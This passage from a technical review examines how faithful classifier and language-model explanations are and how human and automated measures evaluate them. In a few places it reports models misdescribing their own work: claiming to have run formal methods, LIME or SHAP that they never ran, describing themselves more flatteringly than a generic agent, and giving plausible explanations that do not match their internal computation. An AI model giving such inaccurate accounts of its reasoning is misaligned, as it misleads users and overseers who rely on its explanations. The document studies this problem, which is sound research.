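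Still, this approach can test a link that deleting words can't, because a researcher could try to remove "excitement" from the network's vectors even though the word isn't in the Spielberg review. A convincing test would have to separate excitement from praise, perhaps by comparing exciting and calm films that people liked equally.

Bhan and colleagues also applied a version of the method to two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. To answer by reasoning, a model must first identify Ingmar Bergman. In 15–20% of the questions that the models got right, the explanation named the correct intermediate answer, but the researchers couldn't find it in the network's vectors. They call this case the "explainer parrot", and it fits the worry that a model can produce a plausible explanation without having reasoned that way. Some of these cases may only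 reflect the limits of the decoding method.

For the same questions, the researchers calculated a direction that separates faithful from unfaithful explanations and added it to the network's vectors as it wrote. By their own measure, this made 9–11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful.

### Explanations that another model could have written

If self-explanations came only from general knowledge, a different model should be able to write equally good ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this with models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks were predictions from short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so the results apply to sentiment only by analogy.

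As in the first section, the study measured how much an explanation improved an observer's accuracy, but here it divided that gain by the largest gain possible. The observers were other language models. The study then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 family scored 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The other four families scored 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points higher with their own explanations than with the replacements.

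Models' own explanations were consistently better than replacements from other models, which the study attributes to privileged self-knowledge. But the replacements achieved roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful didn't require self-knowledge. The remaining advantage doesn't have to come from a record of the computation either. A model that tends to weight age heavily when it assesses heart disease may also tend to mention age when it explains its assessments, and both tendencies could come from the same training.

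Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no self-knowledge in a related test. It asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in when a user pushes back, and compared their predictions with what they did. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour at least as well, and the most advanced models showed no clear improvement. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because explaining an answer just given is different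 from predicting one's general behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* also found that models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about a generic agent. A model asked whether directors' names affect its labels might therefore be more likely to deny it, though the study didn't test sentiment.

Asking for a more technical explanation doesn't solve the problem. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked Claude, ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1-8B to explain their judgements about whether two records describe the same thing. Claude described its scores as rough estimates, ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal methods, and LLaMA named different methods for different records, including a variant of LIME or SHAP. None of them had run such an algorithm. If a language model gives precise-looking scores to "gripping" and "Spielberg", those scores may only be plausible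 text, unlike scores from a program that deletes the words and reruns the model.

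## What human judgements of explanations measure

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people about them. They may ask how reasonable an explanation is, compare the words it names with words that people highlighted as evidence, or test its simulatability, meaning how well it helps people predict the classifier's labels. These measures can disagree. If a classifier labels "A gripping film from Spielberg" positive because of the director's name, we would expect these results:

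| Measure | "gripping" (unfaithful) | "Spielberg" (faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for reasonableness | high | low |
| Agreement with highlighted words | complete | none |
| Help in predicting the label of "A dull film from Spielberg" | misleading | useful |

Only the prediction test favours the faithful explanation, and it has problems of its own.

### Ratings of how reasonable an explanation is

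*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* trained language models so that the same input words would influence their answers and their explanations. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of explanations from 1 to 3. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The study used the ratings only to check that training hadn't made the explanations less plausible, which is reasonable. The ratings couldn't have shown an improvement in faithfulness, because the raters had no access to the models' internal signals and the original scores were already near the maximum.

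Commonsense explanations don't always get high ratings, as the raters of ConceptNet paths in an earlier section showed.

### A score based on a sentiment word list

*Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (Chen and Ji, 2019) uses a word list instead of human raters. In its main example, two classifiers correctly label a film review as positive. LIME explains one label with the words "a", "moving" and "can", and the other with "perfect", "comfort" and "truly". Chen and Ji consider the second explanation easier to interpret.

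To measure this, they look up each named word in SentiWordNet, which gives words positive, negative and neutral scores. "Truly", for example, has a positive score of 0.625 and a negative score of 0. The totals determine whether the explanation as a whole is positive, negative or has no polarity. It counts as coherent if

- it has a polarity, and this matches the classifier's label, or
- it has no polarity, and the classifier's label is wrong.

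The coherence score is the share of texts with coherent explanations. Suppose that SentiWordNet lists "gripping" as positive and "dull" as negative and has no entry for "Spielberg". Our classifier labels both of these reviews positive:

| Review | Label is | Explanation | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping film from Spielberg | right | "gripping" | yes |
| A gripping film from Spielberg | right | "Spielberg" | no |
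| A dull film from Spielberg | wrong | "dull" | no |
| A dull film from Spielberg | wrong | "Spielberg" | yes |

"Spielberg" is the true explanation in both cases, but it gets credit only when the label is wrong. Chen and Ji justify the second condition by arguing that an explanation without polarity shows why the classifier made a mistake. That is true of the dull film, but a program that always named the word "from" would also get credit whenever the classifier was wrong. The condition also depends on the correct label, which Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using in tests of faithfulness.

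The first condition favours commonsense explanations whether or not they are faithful. A program that used SentiWordNet to pick words from the review that match the label's polarity would score well on any review with such words, even if the classifier chose its labels at random. A commonsense module does something similar when it looks for words linked to pleasant or unpleasant things. It may use SenticNet or ConceptNet instead, but these will mostly rate words such as "excitement" and "murder" the same way SentiWordNet does. Any score based on a sentiment lexicon therefore partly measures agreement between two sources of sentiment knowledge, which does not depend on how the classifier works.

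Chen and Ji mainly wanted to improve classifiers, and the score is better suited to that. They removed SentiWordNet's words from some training sentences and gave these altered sentences a separate label, to teach the classifier that sentiment depends on those words. For one kind of network, this raised the coherence of LIME's explanations from 0.65 to 0.70 on SST and from 0.76 to 0.80 on IMDB, without reducing accuracy. Using the same list for training and scoring is somewhat circular, but a version that chose the words without the list also raised the scores, to 0.68 and 0.78, so the classifiers probably came to rely more on sentiment words.

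That conclusion depends on LIME being faithful, which the score can't establish. Chen and Ji also tried explanations made up of the words whose vectors were most similar to the vector for the whole text. For the original IMDB classifier, these scored 0.23, compared with 0.76 for LIME. The difference shows which method picked more sentiment words, but not which picked the words the classifier used.

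Seven graduate students judged a sample of the explanations, and the scores they gave also rose after the new training, from 0.85 to 0.92 on SST. But they applied the same two conditions, using their own sense of each explanation's polarity. This can make up for gaps in SentiWordNet, though they would still mark "Spielberg" as incoherent when the label was right.

### Agreement with words that people highlighted

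If E is the set of words in an explanation and H is the set that people highlighted, the most common measures of agreement are

IoU = (words in both E and H) / (words in E or H)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of E that is also in H, and recall is the share of H that is also in E. If people highlighted "gripping" and the explanation is "gripping film", IoU is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. If the explanation is "Spielberg", both scores are 0, however much the classifier relied on the name.

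*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues that it can be desirable for explanations to agree with human judgement even when they don't match the network's reasoning. This agreement may make explanations easier to accept, but it also makes unfaithful ones more misleading.

People also disagree with each other. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied posts that annotators had checked for hateful or offensive language. The average intersection over union (IoU) between annotators was 0.35 for English posts and 0.67 for Portuguese ones. An explanation can therefore score low simply because it matches a different reader.

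In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four language models to label the sentiment of film-review sentences and name the words that supported each label. The models' choices agreed moderately with the words people highlighted, mostly scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

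Brandl and Eberle then masked the named words and measured the effect on the model's output. Masking the words the models named had at least as much effect as masking the human highlights, but both effects were strong. The annotators knew nothing about these models, but their highlights did well because film reviews express opinions through words such as "superb", which both people and capable models rely on to judge sentiment. An explanation can therefore pass a deletion test on ordinary reviews without containing any information about the particular model.

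The same study found that attributions were less faithful than the models' own choices, partly because they gave high scores to formatting markers. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the attributions, because the main test masked their words in the order they were ranked. For human highlights and the models' own choices, it tried words out on the model to find the most influential ones and masked those first. Masking the models' choices in random order had a smaller effect.

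*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion on three other classification datasets. Explanations that models gave when asked were less faithful than attributions, and not always closer to human highlights. The paper included misclassified texts, which Brandl and Eberle left out, and where a sensible explanation is most likely to be wrong about the model. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used food recalls and snippets of film reviews, and likewise found that such explanations can match human judgement without fully following the model's decision process.

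### Testing whether explanations help people predict a classifier

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a careful early test of simulatability on sentiment. Their neural classifier labelled short film-review excerpts with 81% accuracy. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 reviews with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its labels for new reviews. They then saw the original 16 with explanations and predicted the labels of the same new reviews again. The new reviews had no explanations, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a review, the classifier's label for it and an edited version. They predicted the label of the edited version before and after seeing an explanation of the original label.

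Hase and Bansal also made sure the classifier was wrong on half of the reviews in the forward test. Otherwise, participants could have predicted its output correctly about 81% of the time just by judging the reviews correctly.

They tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as that a certain word nearly always leads to a positive label. The prototype method shows a similar review from the training data, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the label. The last kind combined all four. On film reviews, participants' average accuracy before they saw explanations was 62.67%. The table shows how much it changed and how participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7:

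| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% margin of error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | ±9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | ±13.3 | 3.85 |
| Combination | +3.8 | ±11.1 | 4.47 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a real gain of several points, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations were useless. LIME did help people with a different task, predicting the outputs of an income classifier, where their accuracy rose by 11 points. The prototype method helped in the counterfactual test when the researchers combined the results from both tasks. These were the only two significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance.

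Participants also rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", so they were judging faithfulness rather than general quality. Yet their ratings didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. LIME had the highest average rating but hardly changed accuracy.

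One of the failures shows how an accurate explanation can do badly on this test. The classifier gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive label. Participants then had to predict the label of an edited version that replaced three words, including "bittersweet". Even if Anchor's rule was true, it didn't help, because it applies only to texts that contain the word. Across all types of explanation, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

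### Explanations that give away the label

An unfaithful explanation can do well on a simulatability test if it reveals the label. In an experiment in *The Explanation Game* (2020), two people guessed the labels of 200 IMDB reviews after seeing only a jumbled cloud of words that a program had selected from each review. A cloud of favourable words makes "positive" an easy guess, whether or not the classifier used those words.

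Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for free-text explanations. A language model acts as the observer and tries to predict another model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation "leaks" the answer. For each example,

gain = (1 if right with input and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with input only, otherwise 0)

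The adjusted score averages the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ · (average gain, leaking) + ½ · (average gain, non-leaking)

For example, suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, with an average gain of 10 points, while the other 20 mislead the observer, with an average gain of −10. The ordinary average is 6 points, but the LAS is 0.

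Hase and colleagues tested the measure on commonsense questions and sentence inference, not sentiment. On commonsense questions, the observer was right 92.3% of the time with one system's explanations and 90.1% with human-written ones. But the adjusted scores were −1.3 for the system's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones, so the system's apparent success came from explanations that gave away its answers. A system built like CAGE, which writes an explanation before answering, had an adjusted score of 3.8.

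They also checked the observer, a language model, by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. The rank correlation between their results and the observer's was 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the gain, so the model was only a rough substitute for a person.

Crowd workers separately rated explanations from 1 to 5. Their ratings were not clearly related to the gain. The best predictor of their ratings was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, so a high rating may partly reflect how clearly an explanation states its conclusion.

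The correction has two weaknesses that would matter for sentiment. Suppose the classifier labels the dull Spielberg film positive and explains that "films are exciting". An observer who would have guessed "negative" from the review alone now guesses "positive", so the false explanation gets a gain of 1. The explanation also leaks the label, but the formula still counts its gain and only limits the leaking group's total weight.

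The other weakness is that nearly all explanations may leak. Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on sentence inference, where the other 3% determined half of the score. Commonsense explanations of sentiment are designed to mention excitement, fear or pleasure, so almost all of them would probably leak.

### Language models in place of people

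Many recent studies use language models as observers because human tests are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on IMDB and other datasets. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

Some observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets with only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To do this, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Explanations usually improved scores only a little. On IMDB, the observers gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever explanations they had, so they were in effect classifying the reviews themselves.

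Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this, because observers have to work out what each label means. But Poché and colleagues added a baseline that "explains" each prediction by naming the class, and it beat every real method they compared it with. Observers can learn from this baseline what the labels mean, but not how the classifier chooses between them. The observers were fairly small models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

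### Measured correlations between plausibility and faithfulness

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured agreement with human highlights and faithfulness on the same explanations. They keep the 20% of words with the highest attribution scores and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with kept words − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text)

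In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. It gives 0.72 to "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone, and 0.50 to an empty text. Retention is the two words' gain over the empty text divided by the full text's gain, or 0.22 / 0.28 ≈ 0.79. They compare this with the retention of 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of those selections that the explanation beats, here 92%.

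For each of three language models, the correlation between win rate and overlap with human highlights (IoU) was between −0.04 and 0.04 on about 400 sentence-inference examples. Samples of this size had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a strong relationship is unlikely, at least when win rate is the measure of faithfulness.

However, the faithfulness measure is unstable. When the researchers replaced the other words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the win rate in the illustration dropped from 92% to 68%. In the most extreme real case, also on sentence inference, it dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%. Errors in measuring faithfulness tend to weaken its correlation with anything else, so the true relationship may be stronger than measured.

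Muscato and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between whole systems. Their systems use attention weights as explanations, and most are trained to match human highlights. Across the ten systems they list for English posts, agreement with the highlights has a correlation of about −0.1 with comprehensiveness. Across the nine for Portuguese, the correlation is about 0.8, but it falls to about 0.3 when the systems with the highest and lowest agreement are excluded. There are too few systems for either language's correlation to be reliable.

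*LExT* (2025) reports a more positive relationship between plausibility and faithfulness on medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored well on both, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored badly on both. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation for individual explanations. A more capable model may write explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful, even if the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is no more likely to be faithful.

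*CAuSE* (2025), which explains classifiers that take images and text together, instead describes a trade-off. One version of its explainer produced text closer to human explanations but matched the classifier's predictions less well. None of these four studies measured the correlation on sentiment, where it probably depends on how often the classifier relies on accidental cues.

### What human measures are good for

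A complete list of a neural network's parameters and every step of its arithmetic for one review would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the network's label for that review, but nobody could learn anything from it. Faithfulness measures such as comprehensiveness can't detect whether people can learn from an explanation, so researchers also need to test explanations on people.

Simulatability also has the advantage of checking people's predictions against the classifier's output rather than relying on anyone's opinion of the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that language models' explanations helped people predict the models' answers to altered questions. The explanations reduced people's tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how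 the researchers had altered the questions.

Agreement with human highlights is also useful once other tests have shown that an explanation is faithful. If deletion tests and edited reviews confirm that "Spielberg" determined the label, the IoU of 0 is evidence that the classifier relies on something readers wouldn't accept as a reason, and no longer counts against the explanation. The classifier's developers may then want to retrain it.
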